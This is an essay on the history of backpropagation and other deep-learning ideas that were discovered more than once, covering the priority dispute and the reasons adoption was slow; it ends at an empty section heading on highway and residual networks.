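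The aerospace engineer Henry Kelley presented a method for this in May 1960. Arthur Bryson and a colleague described a similar one, with worked examples including the fastest climb for a supersonic interceptor and the longest range for an orbital glider. Both used the adjoint method, which computes a trial flight forwards in time and its sensitivities backwards, then uses the sensitivities to adjust the settings. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the same procedure more simply, using only the chain rule.

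They could build on the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics for finding best paths, which dated back to the eighteenth century. Kelley credited his main idea to a lecture that Richard Courant gave in 1941, and Griewank traces the backward equations to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. Kelley and the others could also have known about neural networks, since Frank Rosenblatt had introduced his perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns, in 1958, but they didn't need one to plan a flight.

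Schmidhuber (2014) points out in *Who invented backpropagation?* that these methods passed information only from one stage to the stage before, so they did not provide for connections that skip a stage. He adds that they did not exploit sparsity by leaving out calculations for pairs of quantities that do not affect each other.

The first omission would not have mattered for a plain layered network, which has no connections that skip a layer. The second might have mattered, because a layer of 100 units with 100 inputs has 10,000 weights, and each weight directly affects only one unit. An engineer who wrote out the effect of every weight on every unit would have a table of a million numbers, at least 990,000 of them zero. Anyone who tried this would probably soon have stopped computing the zeros, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that such improvements may have seemed obvious at the time.

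Dreyfus himself made the connection much later, in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990). He pointed out that joining all the training examples into a single large network makes training a standard control problem of the kind that the formulas of the early 1960s already covered. By 1990, others had been training networks this way for several years.

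### From Amari to Speelpenning, 1967 to 1980

In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari, working on neural networks in Japan, proposed training all the layers of a network together by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using one example, or a few, at a time. He and his student Saito tried this on a five-layer network with two trainable layers, and it learned to separate classes of patterns that a single layer could not.

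Amari could build on stochastic gradient descent, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had published in 1951. According to Schmidhuber, Amari lacked the efficient backward pass. That method is easy to overlook when only two layers of a network learn, because someone can work out the formulas by hand and there is little repeated work to save.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, wanted to know how rounding errors build up. A computer rounds nearly every number it calculates, and some of those errors affect the final result far more than others. In the two-weight network, ∂E/∂h is 2, so a rounding error of 0.001 in h would change E by about 0.002. To estimate the total error, Linnainmaa needed this derivative for every intermediate value, and the backward pass computes them all at once. He told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen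 park in 1970.

His master's thesis of that year contains the general algorithm, for calculations with any pattern of connections, and FORTRAN code for it. It doesn't mention neural networks. Linnainmaa had studied optimisation, the field with the most obvious use for quickly computed gradients, but it didn't particularly interest him and he didn't promote his method for it. He wrote the thesis in Finnish and first published some of the results in English in 1976. According to Griewank, the work got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

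A Soviet group led by G. M. Ostrovskii published closely related work in 1971. They were modelling chemical processes, in which the product of one stage becomes the raw material of the next. Griewank writes that Ostrovskii had found and used the method "some five years earlier" than Linnainmaa. If so, Ostrovskii had the method first, although Linnainmaa was the first to publish it. But Griewank gives no evidence for the date, so a claim of priority based on it would be risky. The group could have drawn on Pontryagin's work, but again they made no connection with neural networks.

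As a student at Harvard, Paul Werbos tried to express Sigmund Freud's theory of the mind in equations, including the flow of what Freud called psychic energy. This led him to a way of sending derivatives backwards through a network of smooth units. He later dated the discovery to about 1971, but the earliest document of it is his 1974 doctoral thesis. After his committee had declined to accept the network as a topic, he used the method in the thesis to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. The thesis has only a preliminary discussion of neural networks. Schmidhuber regards a paper that Werbos presented in 1981 and published in 1982 as the first to apply the efficient algorithm to them.

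Werbos had better access to the earlier work than most of the others. He had studied decision and control, and his committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had written a 1969 textbook with Bryson that covered the control engineers' method. Yet when Werbos described his idea, Ho doubted that it would work, which suggests that neither saw it as the textbook's method. Werbos's discovery looks independent, although someone with a different education might not have made it.

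Bert Speelpenning's supervisor at the University of Illinois, Bill Gear, asked him to write a program that would generate efficient code for the derivatives of systems of equations. Speelpenning, who was also not thinking about neural networks, arrived at the backward pass while working out how a compiler might speed this up. His 1980 thesis describes a program that could derive and apply the backward pass automatically for a given calculation. Linnainmaa's English paper had appeared four years earlier, but Griewank describes Speelpenning's route as separate.

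### Three discoveries in the 1980s

By the early 1980s, some researchers had stated the problem of training neural networks quite precisely. An output unit is easy to correct because the training data include the right answer, but nobody knew how to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Three people solved this problem at about the same time.

The psychologist David Rumelhart, in San Diego, worked out backpropagation in 1982. He had read *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of networks with one trainable layer, and he wanted a way to train more layers. He knew the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised for training one layer. Rumelhart first treated all the units as linear, worked out the derivatives for several layers, and then put the sigmoids back in. He realised only afterwards that he had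 derived gradient descent.

Rumelhart also took a hint from Rosenblatt, who in 1962 had described a "back-propagating" procedure that used rules of thumb to assign errors to hidden units. The procedure was different from backpropagation and did not work well, but it gave Rumelhart the idea of sending errors backwards through a network. Rumelhart later said that he had not known about Werbos.

David Parker described his version in a technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985, and Yann LeCun published his in the same year. Neither obviously drew on Rumelhart's work, which was still unpublished, so the three count as a simultaneous discovery. All three rediscovered a method that Werbos had published in 1982. LeCun's version is probably the least exact match, because the title of his 1986 paper refers to a network of threshold units, which switch fully on or off and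 so have no useful slope to send backwards.

In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented the method as "a new learning procedure" in their *Nature* paper *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They did not know its history, but unlike most of the earlier discoverers, they had experiments that showed what it was good for. In one early test, Geoffrey Hinton gave a network eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and trained it to switch on whichever output matched the input. To pass eight different signals through three units, the network had to develop its own code, which researchers call an internal representation, and it did so without error.

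### How many discoveries?

The table lists the discoverers roughly in order of publication. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus share one entry because they worked on the same problem in the same field, and it would be hard to establish how much they drew on each other's work.

| Discoverer | Date | Problem | What they derived | What was missing | Counts under the strict standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
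| Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | 1960–62 | Best flight paths | Backward pass, stage by stage | Neural networks, irregular connections | No |
| Amari | 1967 | Classifying patterns | Gradient descent for several layers | Efficient backward pass | No |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | Rounding errors | General backward pass | Neural networks | No |
| Ostrovskii | 1971, perhaps found about 1965 | Chemical processes | Backward pass for process models | Neural networks | No |
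| Werbos | About 1971, thesis 1974, applied to networks 1981–82 | A mathematical model of the mind | General backward pass | A full application to networks, until 1981 | Yes |
| Speelpenning | 1980 | Generating code for derivatives | Automatic backward pass | Neural networks | No |
| Parker | 1985 | Training hidden units | Backward pass for networks | A prominent publication | Yes |
| LeCun | 1985 | Training hidden units | Learning rule for layered networks | Possibly smooth units | Yes |
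| Rumelhart | 1982, published 1986 | Training hidden units | Backward pass for networks | Knowledge of the earlier work | Yes |

If we loosely count everyone, in any field, who independently worked out how to compute gradients through a series of stages or layers, there were nine discoveries. Griewank's history would add more, including a 1983 theorem by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen and a rediscovery of his own. In the summer of 1987, a colleague challenged Griewank to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. He could not find one, but he rediscovered the backward pass while trying. He had some help, since the challenge gave him some idea of what was feasible.

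By a strict standard, an independent discoverer of backpropagation must have had the efficient backward pass, applied it to neural networks and shown no sign of borrowing it. Only Werbos, Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart meet this standard. Amari does not because he lacked the efficient method, and Linnainmaa, Ostrovskii, Speelpenning and the control engineers do not because they did not apply theirs to networks. Even four may be too many if LeCun's threshold units or Werbos's training in control theory count against them.

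If any method that does the same job counts, whatever its field, only Amari's clearly fails, and eight discoveries remain.

Either way, backpropagation was atypical. On the loose count, it was discovered eight more times in the 25 years after Kelley's discovery, or about once every three years. Clancy's illustration gave an important idea a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, which would mean an average wait of ten years. But historians have also searched unusually hard for backpropagation's discoverers because it became so important.

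The loose count also leaves out a delay of nearly two decades. Control engineers had a workable method by 1962, and people kept rediscovering the calculation, but by Schmidhuber's dating nobody applied an efficient version to neural networks, where it was most needed, until 1981.

### The argument over credit

In 2019 Honda awarded Hinton a prize for his work on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In its announcement, Honda credited him with creating several technologies, including backpropagation. Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique in April 2020. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, he listed six false or misleading attributions and argued that Hinton's best-known publications had helped cause them by leaving out earlier work.

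Schmidhuber argues that Linnainmaa was the first to publish backpropagation, in 1970, and that Werbos was the first to apply it to neural networks. He thinks researchers should get credit for inventing a method if they invented it, and for popularizing it if they popularized it. In his view, a researcher who unknowingly reinvents something has done nothing wrong, but must acknowledge the earlier work after learning of it. He complains that several people who republished backpropagation in the 1980s did not cite their predecessors even in later surveys.

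Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation". He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his coauthors had failed to cite those people because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for showing clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular. He said press reports naming him as the inventor were completely wrong.

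So they largely agree about who came first, but disagree more about the value of the 1986 experiments. Schmidhuber accepts that the experiments showed useful representations forming in hidden layers, but he describes them as an experimental analysis of a known method, done when computing was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970. He also says that Amari's network had learned internal representations about two decades earlier. Hinton's claim still holds if it is about persuading other people, since Amari's demonstration had not led many researchers to train networks that way.

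Rumelhart was relaxed about who discovered backpropagation. In a 1995 interview he counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries, and he was willing to believe that Amari's was one of them. He thought his group had also realised what they could do with the method, whereas others had not done much with it. He conceded his group could have searched harder for precursors, but said they did not know there were any.

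Schmidhuber acknowledges that he has a stake in this history, because his own laboratory's work features prominently in his version. He does not claim backpropagation for himself, though, and less involved writers support his main point. *Differentiable Visual Computing* says that the reverse mode most likely first took shape in 1970, with precursors in the 1960s. Griewank is less interested in naming the first discoverer. He describes "many incarnations" of the method, in various fields, since the late 1960s or earlier, and his account of Ostrovskii allows that Linnainmaa may not have been the first to find it.

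The missing citations that Schmidhuber objects to are weak evidence that the discoverers of the 1980s had not heard of Linnainmaa or Werbos. Someone who had borrowed the idea might also have left them out, but they are consistent with Rumelhart's account that he reached the method through the delta rule. Independent discovery would not excuse the omissions in later surveys, which were written when the earlier work was easier to find.

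Hinton's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics revived the argument. In *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, Wadhwa (2024) cited Schmidhuber among the critics and saw a deeper problem in how society rewards innovation. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* objected that the Nobel citation was for the Boltzmann machine, a different kind of network, not for backpropagation. In remarks quoted in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton called the prize recognition for a large community and named Rumelhart, with whom he had worked on backpropagation, as one of his two main mentors.

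## Why did backpropagation take so long to catch on?

Leibniz had the chain rule in the 1670s, and control engineers had a workable backward pass by about 1960. Neural network researchers did not widely use one until the mid-1980s, although they had wanted something like it for more than twenty years. In a 1961 review of the field for an engineering journal, J. K. Hawkins thought networks with several layers were the most attractive way forward, but reported that nobody had a general rule for training the intermediate layers. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes three American groups that tried and failed to solve this problem in the 1960s.

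### Units that switch on and off

Most of their networks used a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed in 1943. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. (Some machines used +1 and −1, which makes no difference here.) A graph of the output against the total looks like a single step.

One layer of these units can compute only a limited set of functions. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on, a function called exclusive-or. Call the weights a and b and the threshold c. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so c can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed c. But then a + b exceeds 2c, which is at least as large as c, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A hidden unit that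 detects this case and suppresses the output solves the problem, as Hawkins and others knew.

Hidden units that used a step function were difficult to train. Gradient descent uses the slope of a unit's activation function, but a step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

A small network has one input x = 1, weights w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 2, a target of 0, and a hidden unit that outputs 1 when w₁x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit is on, so the network's output is 2 and the error is 2² / 2 = 2. Raising or lowering w₁ by 0.01 leaves the error at 2, so the gradient for w₁ is 0. Training therefore never changes w₁, even though lowering it below 0 would eliminate the error. With a sigmoid instead of a step, the gradient for w₁ would be about 0.56, so training would lower the weight.

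Removing the step does not help either. Without it, y = w₂(w₁x) = (w₁w₂)x, so a single weight could replace both, and extra layers add nothing. A hidden unit needs a response that is nonlinear but continuous. Terrence Sejnowski, who trained NETtalk, told Olazaran that the step and the sigmoid are very similar functions, but that mathematically "it's like night to day".

### What the three groups tried

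Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron received images through a grid of 400 photocells. In most experiments, he wired the first layer at random and trained only the second. He proved that his training rule would find suitable weights for the second layer whenever they existed. The rule needed a right answer for each unit, and hidden units had none, so for those he used the rules of thumb that later gave Rumelhart a hint. Liu explains in an essay on the history of backpropagation that Rosenblatt had to make the first layer learn much more slowly than the second. Otherwise, the first layer kept changing while the second was still adapting to it.

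In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of open questions and described most of them, including how to train a perceptron's earlier layers, as "mopping-up" operations. He was much more worried about how a perceptron could tell a figure from its background.

At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff were already using gradient descent to train ADALINE, a single unit. They got around the step function by measuring the error before it, comparing the desired output with the weighted sum instead of the final yes or no. The sum changes smoothly with each weight, so the error has a slope that gradient descent can follow. But this method requires knowing the unit's desired output, so they could not use it on hidden units.

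Widrow and his colleagues built the MADALINE, in which several ADALINEs voted and the majority decided the output. If the majority was wrong, the training rule adjusted only units that had voted the wrong way but were close to switching, so as to disturb the network as little as possible. Widrow also tried to train the second layer. In 1962 he reported some success with a network that had three units in the first layer and one in the second, but he never found a general rule. He later said that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

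A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same trouble with its own machine, Minos. In a 1965 book, Nils Nilsson of SRI wrote that there were no efficient rules for training all the layers of such a machine. His colleague Charles Rosen told Olazaran that everybody was aware of the problem.

### Why did nobody drop the step?

Liu tentatively ranks bad luck as the most likely explanation. Luck could explain why one group missed the answer, but it is less convincing as the reason three groups missed it when they all worked on the problem for years and kept the same kind of unit.

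Liu's second guess is that biology misled early neural network researchers, because everyone believed that real neurons either fire or do not. This probably influenced some of them, but Widrow said he was doing engineering and was not trying to model nature. He had written his doctoral thesis on quantization, the rounding of smooth signals to a limited set of values, which may have made stepped outputs seem natural to him. Rosenblatt even analysed perceptrons with continuous outputs in his 1962 book. Rosenblatt had smooth units and Widrow had gradient descent, but neither combined the two in a network with a hidden layer.

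Fear of local minima is a weaker explanation for the delay in the 1960s. A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change can improve, even though much better weights exist elsewhere, and gradient descent can get stuck in one. But Widrow published a training procedure for two layers that had no guarantee of working, because he had found by experiment that it did. He seems unlikely to have rejected backpropagation for lacking a guarantee.

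The failures of the early 1960s came before Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which people often blame for the delay. In it, they gave their "intuitive judgement" that adding more layers would be sterile. According to Olazaran, Widrow had mostly moved on to adaptive antennas and filters by about 1966, partly because he could not train more layers. SRI switched to building a robot in the same year. Many of Minsky and Papert's arguments were well known by then, so they may have had some effect before the book appeared. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but could not get money for a large project, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

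The book probably helped keep the field small in the 1970s, which left fewer people to look for a training method. But it also gave later readers a clear problem to solve, and Rumelhart saw exclusive-or as the key.

### When many searchers count as few

The three groups' searches seem to have been correlated. They built different machines and had different aims, but all of them tried to train hidden units that jumped between two values. A fourth group using the same kind of unit would probably not have helped much.

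The earlier toy calculation can include a shared assumption. Let q be the chance that the assumption rules out the method. If it does not, each of n searchers has a chance p of finding the method in a year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then:

P = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With a hundred searchers and p at 1 per cent, P is 63 per cent if q is zero. If q is 80 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, P falls to 13 per cent, about the same as for 13 fully independent searchers. A thousand searchers who shared the assumption would have a 20 per cent chance, the same as about 22 independent ones. Waiting longer does not help much either, because P cannot rise above 20 per cent unless somebody questions the assumption.

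Many of the people who did find the backward pass came from outside these groups. Linnainmaa and the control engineers worked with smooth quantities, so they had no step function to remove. Werbos had complained in a 1968 article that the standard model neuron could only output 0 or 1. Rumelhart began with linear units, and by his time the assumption of binary outputs had weakened, since Stephen Grossberg and others had already used sigmoid units.

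### Turning down a method that worked

We know much of what happened after the discovery only from interviews that researchers gave years later. Many of these are in *Talking Nets*, an oral history whose publisher notes that the interviewees agree about some things and disagree about more. Anderson and Rosenfeld interviewed Rumelhart in March 1993 (*Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, 1993), about eleven years after he worked out the method, though Liu dates the interview to 1995. Olazaran interviewed several of the same people around 1989, so his history is a useful check on these accounts.

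Werbos recalled that he first offered the idea to his Harvard committee in about 1971, as a project for a computer course. They shared Ho's doubts and told Werbos to prove some theorems first, and later to find a patron. He tried Grossberg, who replied that the work was either wrong or already done. Werbos then cut the idea down to a short paper that he thought was childishly obvious. The committee agreed that it would work, but said it was too simple for a doctorate. He told Olazaran much the same story about this paper, which he dated to 1972. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the committee, finally rescued him by suggesting the model of nationalism.

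Werbos also went to see Minsky. In *Talking Nets*, he recalled Minsky saying that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos had brought a textbook with recordings of real neurons, which showed volleys of spikes that varied in strength. In the account Werbos gave Olazaran, Minsky again appealed to the standard model of the neuron. Werbos suspected that Minsky also disliked an idea that got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*.

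Minsky brought up the episode himself when Olazaran interviewed him, although Olazaran had to supply Werbos's name. He agreed that Werbos had had the idea, but called it trivial and said he had not considered it practical. He said it typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult, that such methods usually got stuck at a local minimum, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow. He did not mention spikes. In both accounts, Minsky knew of the idea and turned it down, but the reasons differ. By the time of the interview, Minsky was publicly criticising the new networks on practical grounds, which may have affected what he remembered. Werbos may also have remembered the reply that made him look best.

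Werbos had another explanation for Minsky's attitude. Minsky had once built a learning system, the "jitters machine", that changed selected variables and measured the effects. By Werbos's account, it could estimate only one derivative at a time, so it learned very slowly and put Minsky off the whole approach. Backpropagation would have removed that difficulty.

Werbos says that after his doctorate, government agencies held back two of his reports. One, for the US defence research agency DARPA, described backpropagation in detail and showed that a military model for forecasting conflict explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in Latin American data. He published an article about the work in 1978, but a page limit forced him to leave out the appendix on the algorithm. In the other report, he used the method to examine a natural gas model at the Department of Energy, and he had to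 wait until about 1986 for permission to publish. If he is right, the agencies were suppressing embarrassing results, and the algorithm happened to be in the same reports.

That part of the story rests on Werbos's own memory, but Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, confirmed another setback. In 1975 Werbos lent him a report on his thesis work, and Kanal later admitted that it had got buried under other papers. Its title referred to prediction in the behavioural sciences, and Kanal wondered whether he would have paid more attention if it had mentioned neural networks.

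### Hinton's doubts

Rumelhart had an easier audience, but his version still started slowly. When he told Geoffrey Hinton about it in 1982, Hinton said it would not work, because two hidden units that start with identical weights produce the same output and receive the same corrections, so they stay identical throughout training. This is true, but starting with random weights prevents it. Hinton then objected that the method would get stuck in local minima. He also tried to use it to produce an obscure effect, where a network quickly relearns something it has partly forgotten, and lost interest when this failed.

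Hinton went back to the Boltzmann machine, a network whose theory he found much more satisfying. He spent over a year trying to improve it before deciding that it was too slow, and found that it could get stuck in local minima too. He then asked his students to program backpropagation, but they refused. They had learned from the Boltzmann work that neurons send each other bits, so they thought a network that passed real numbers was ridiculous. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

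Even then he nearly gave up. He tested backpropagation on the network with eight inputs and three hidden units, and the weights did not look the way he expected. He concluded that the method was not that good, but then he checked the error and saw that it was zero.

Rumelhart also had doubts about backpropagation. At a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, he had slides ready for talks on backpropagation and competitive learning, and chose to present competitive learning. Sejnowski was more willing to try backpropagation. Liu quotes him as saying that he soon found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

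Werbos disputes that Rumelhart found the method independently. He told Olazaran that he believed the idea had spread from him by word of mouth, and he remembered a party near Harvard where a stranger had already heard of a way to get all the derivatives in a single pass. In Mind Matters' *Paul Werbos* (2021), he still denied that anyone had rediscovered it independently. Rumelhart rejected the claim, and Olazaran leaves it as an allegation, which seems fair. Someone who heard a rumour like the one at the party could have learned that such a method was possible, but there is no evidence that the rumour reached Rumelhart.

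### Finding it was only the first delay

Backpropagation caught on slowly because discovering the method, recognising what it was good for, and getting other people to adopt it each took years. About eleven years separated Kelley's backward pass from Werbos's idea of training neural networks with one. Werbos then promoted the idea for a decade but persuaded almost nobody. Rumelhart's version took four years to be published, even though he worked with people who were looking for a way to train hidden units.

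A rediscovery rate measures only discovery, not adoption. If backpropagation vanished and someone found it again ten years later, others could easily take another ten years to start using it. Knowing that it worked would probably shorten that delay, since Hinton's objections would not have lasted long against such evidence, but Werbos had none to offer.

### Was hardware the real limit?

These rejections would matter much less if the computers of the time were too slow for neural networks anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *the perceptron controversy* argues that networks could not have taken off twenty years earlier because they would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's funding at the US Office of Naval Research, similarly told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had lived in the wrong period, and that more money would not have helped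 because nobody could yet build the machines he needed. On this view, people adopted backpropagation about as soon as they could.

Papert, a critic of the method, disagreed. In 1988 he wrote that the recent demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could have done them in 1970 "with ease". He meant this as a criticism, because he thought the demonstrations solved only toy problems.

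He was probably right about the computing. In one demonstration, a network with four inputs, four hidden units and one output learned to tell whether an odd number of its inputs were on after 45,200 presentations. The network has 25 adjustable numbers, including a threshold for each unit. At six operations per number per presentation, the run needs about 6.8 million operations, plus the work of computing the sigmoids. A large scientific computer in the early 1960s could do 100,000 operations a second, so the run would have taken a few minutes.

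More impressive demonstrations would have been harder to afford. One training run of NETtalk took about 12 hours of computer time in the 1980s. If computing was about 1,000 times cheaper by then than in 1970, as Schmidhuber estimates, the same run in 1970 would have cost as much as 12,000 hours did in the 1980s. Researchers also came to accept slower learning as computing got cheaper. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s a method was considered efficient if it learned in a few thousand trials, but by the late 1980s people did not mind a million.

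Slow hardware therefore does not explain why nobody trained a small network with backpropagation in the 1960s, but it is a good reason to doubt that many people would have adopted the method then. It may also have made people less willing to try an idea they did not believe in. When Werbos was a student, computer time was so scarce that he took computer courses partly to get some. Hinton was sceptical of backpropagation too, but by the mid-1980s he could test it in a weekend, and he found that he was wrong.

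## Which other deep-learning ideas were found more than once?

Most of backpropagation's discoverers worked in separate fields and did not hear of each other for years. Deep-learning researchers since about 2010 have rarely been so isolated, because they can usually read a rival's new paper within days. They still reach the same ideas separately, sometimes within weeks of each other, but it is harder to rule out that one of them had heard something of the other's work.

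### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a range of plausible codes for each image, and the program picks one at random. Training also pushes these ranges towards a standard bell curve. After training, the decoder can turn a random code drawn from that curve into a new image.

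The random draw makes training difficult. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the training program needs to know how the error would change if either changed slightly, but a number picked at random has no obvious slope. The usual way around this gave such noisy estimates that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, judged it impractical. They drew the randomness separately instead:

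z = μ + σε

Here z is a one-number code and ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = −1, then z = 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. With ε unchanged, raising μ by 0.01 raises z to 1.51, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers it to 1.49. Since z has a slope with respect to both μ and σ, backpropagation can pass through the random step.

Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted their paper in December 2013. Less than a month later, *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, by Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) at Google DeepMind, described the same trick and the same way of training an encoder and decoder together. Rezende and his colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously". Kingma and Welling agreed in a later version of their own paper, which is stronger evidence because they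 were first and gained nothing by sharing the credit.

The two methods match closely, but the DeepMind team stacked several layers of random codes, while the Amsterdam pair tested one. The DeepMind team also derived their gradients a second way, from theorems that Price published in 1958 and Bonnet in 1964.

Both teams built on earlier work. Kingma and Welling cited an October 2013 paper in which Wierstra and two colleagues trained an autoencoder with on-off codes. They also noted that Salimans and Knowles had used a similar trick that year for a different statistical problem. At least three groups therefore have a claim to the trick, and two to the full variational autoencoder.

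### Flow matching

Many image generators gradually turn random noise into a picture. One kind, called a flow, learns a velocity for every point along the way, where a point is a complete list of pixel values. Older training methods were slow because they had to simulate the path from noise to picture at every training step.

Flow matching avoids the simulation. The training program picks some noise x₀, a real image x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, then finds the point that far along the straight line between them:

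xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

It trains the network v to predict the velocity along that line by minimising the average of |v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)|². For a single pixel with x₀ = −1, x₁ = 3 and t = 0.25, the point is 0 and the velocity is 4. Other lines can pass through 0 at the same moment with different velocities. If half the lines through that point have velocity 4 and half have −2, the network minimises its error by predicting the average, 1. Moving noise samples along these average velocities still produces images with the right distribution.

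Three teams published flow matching within about a month in 2022. Liu, Gong and a co-author published *Flow Straight and Fast* in early September, calling the method "rectified flow". Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden followed at the end of the month with *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, and Lipman, Chen and colleagues published *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* in early October.

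Their papers look less alike than they are. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden mostly used a curved path:

xₜ = cos(πt/2)·x₀ + sin(πt/2)·x₁

With the same pixel and the same t, the point is then about 0.22 and the velocity about 4.95. They also wrote the quantity to minimise as |v|² − 2v·u, where u is the velocity along the path. This differs from the squared error |v − u|² only by |u|², which does not depend on the network, so the best network is the same. Lipman and colleagues allowed a family of paths, including those of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Liu and Gong retrained on pairs that the first flow had produced, to make the paths straighter so that generation could take as little as one step.

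Later researchers treat the three as one method. *Local Flow Matching Generative Models* notes that flow matching was "also proposed as" the other two. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) shows that Lipman's version and the first round of Liu and Gong's are equivalent when the starting noise follows a standard bell curve, the usual case for generating images. Liu and Gong's later rounds have no counterpart in Lipman's paper.

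The three discoveries were probably independent, because a month is very little time to read a rival's paper, derive the theory and train image models. But others had nearly reached the same idea before them. Lipman and colleagues cite the same two earlier attempts to train flows without simulation as Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden do, and give much the same reasons why these fell short. Lipman and colleagues add that one of their main theorems also follows from a result Stefano Peluchetti published in 2021.

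All three papers appeared at the 2023 ICLR conference, so they can be used to test Huang's count of simultaneous discoveries there. The final versions of the papers by Lipman and colleagues and by Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden cite each other, so Huang's citation check excludes one of the clearest multiple discoveries in the field.

### An activation function found by hand and by machine

By 2017 the usual activation function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A smoother alternative multiplies the input by its own sigmoid:

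f(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

This gives 1.76 for an input of 2 and −0.24 for an input of −2.

Researchers arrived at the SiLU in three ways. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from dropout, a training method that switches units off at random. They asked what a unit would output on average if its chance of staying on rose with its input. Using the cumulative normal distribution for that chance gave the GELU, their main proposal. They also tried a sigmoid, which gave a function they named the SiLU, and found that it worked slightly less well. The current text of their paper dates from 2023, so it does not by itself prove that they had the SiLU in June 2016.

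In February 2017, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the same function for programs that learn by trial and error in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They had previously worked on energy-based networks for such programs. Their companion paper, *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017), gives exactly the same formula.

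The last discovery was partly automatic. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (October 2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a computer assemble candidate functions from simple pieces, train a small image classifier with each one, and keep the functions that scored best. The best was x · sigmoid(βx), which they named Swish. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two larger image classifiers by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. They acknowledged that Swish with β = 1 was Elfwing's function.

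Although a computer search can't have read anyone's paper, the people who designed this one had. Ramachandran and colleagues compared Swish with the GELU and noted that the two curves are very similar when Swish has β = 1.4. They also chose the functions that the search could combine. One of their ten ways to combine two numbers was to multiply one by the sigmoid of the other, so the search only had to put x in both places. With 25 functions to apply to each of the two inputs, there were at most 25 × 25 × 10, or 6,250, candidates of the simplest form. The design of the search therefore contained part of the answer, which is a mild form of contamination. The search did show that this combination performed better than the alternatives, which nobody could have known from the list of functions.

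### Translation with two networks

Encoder-decoder translation uses one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn that list into a sentence in another language. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford published a version in October 2013. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues in Montreal published theirs in June 2014, and Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google followed in September 2014.

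The three systems were related but did different jobs. The Oxford encoder combined neighbouring words step by step, while the other teams used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Cho's team mainly used theirs to score phrases for an existing translation program. Sutskever and colleagues translated whole sentences with the network alone, and came close to the best conventional systems. They discussed both earlier papers, so they knew of them by the time they published. Without notebooks or drafts, it is hard to tell how much they had worked out before reading the earlier papers, and the three papers look as much like successive improvements as separate discoveries.

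The recurrent encoder and decoder for translation is a better example of a later rediscovery. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco proposed it in Spain in 1997, but could test it only on very small problems. Researchers in 2014 had far more text and far faster chips, so they could show that the approach worked on real languages. As with backpropagation, the second discovery mattered more because people could see how the idea could be used.

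### Highway networks and residual networks

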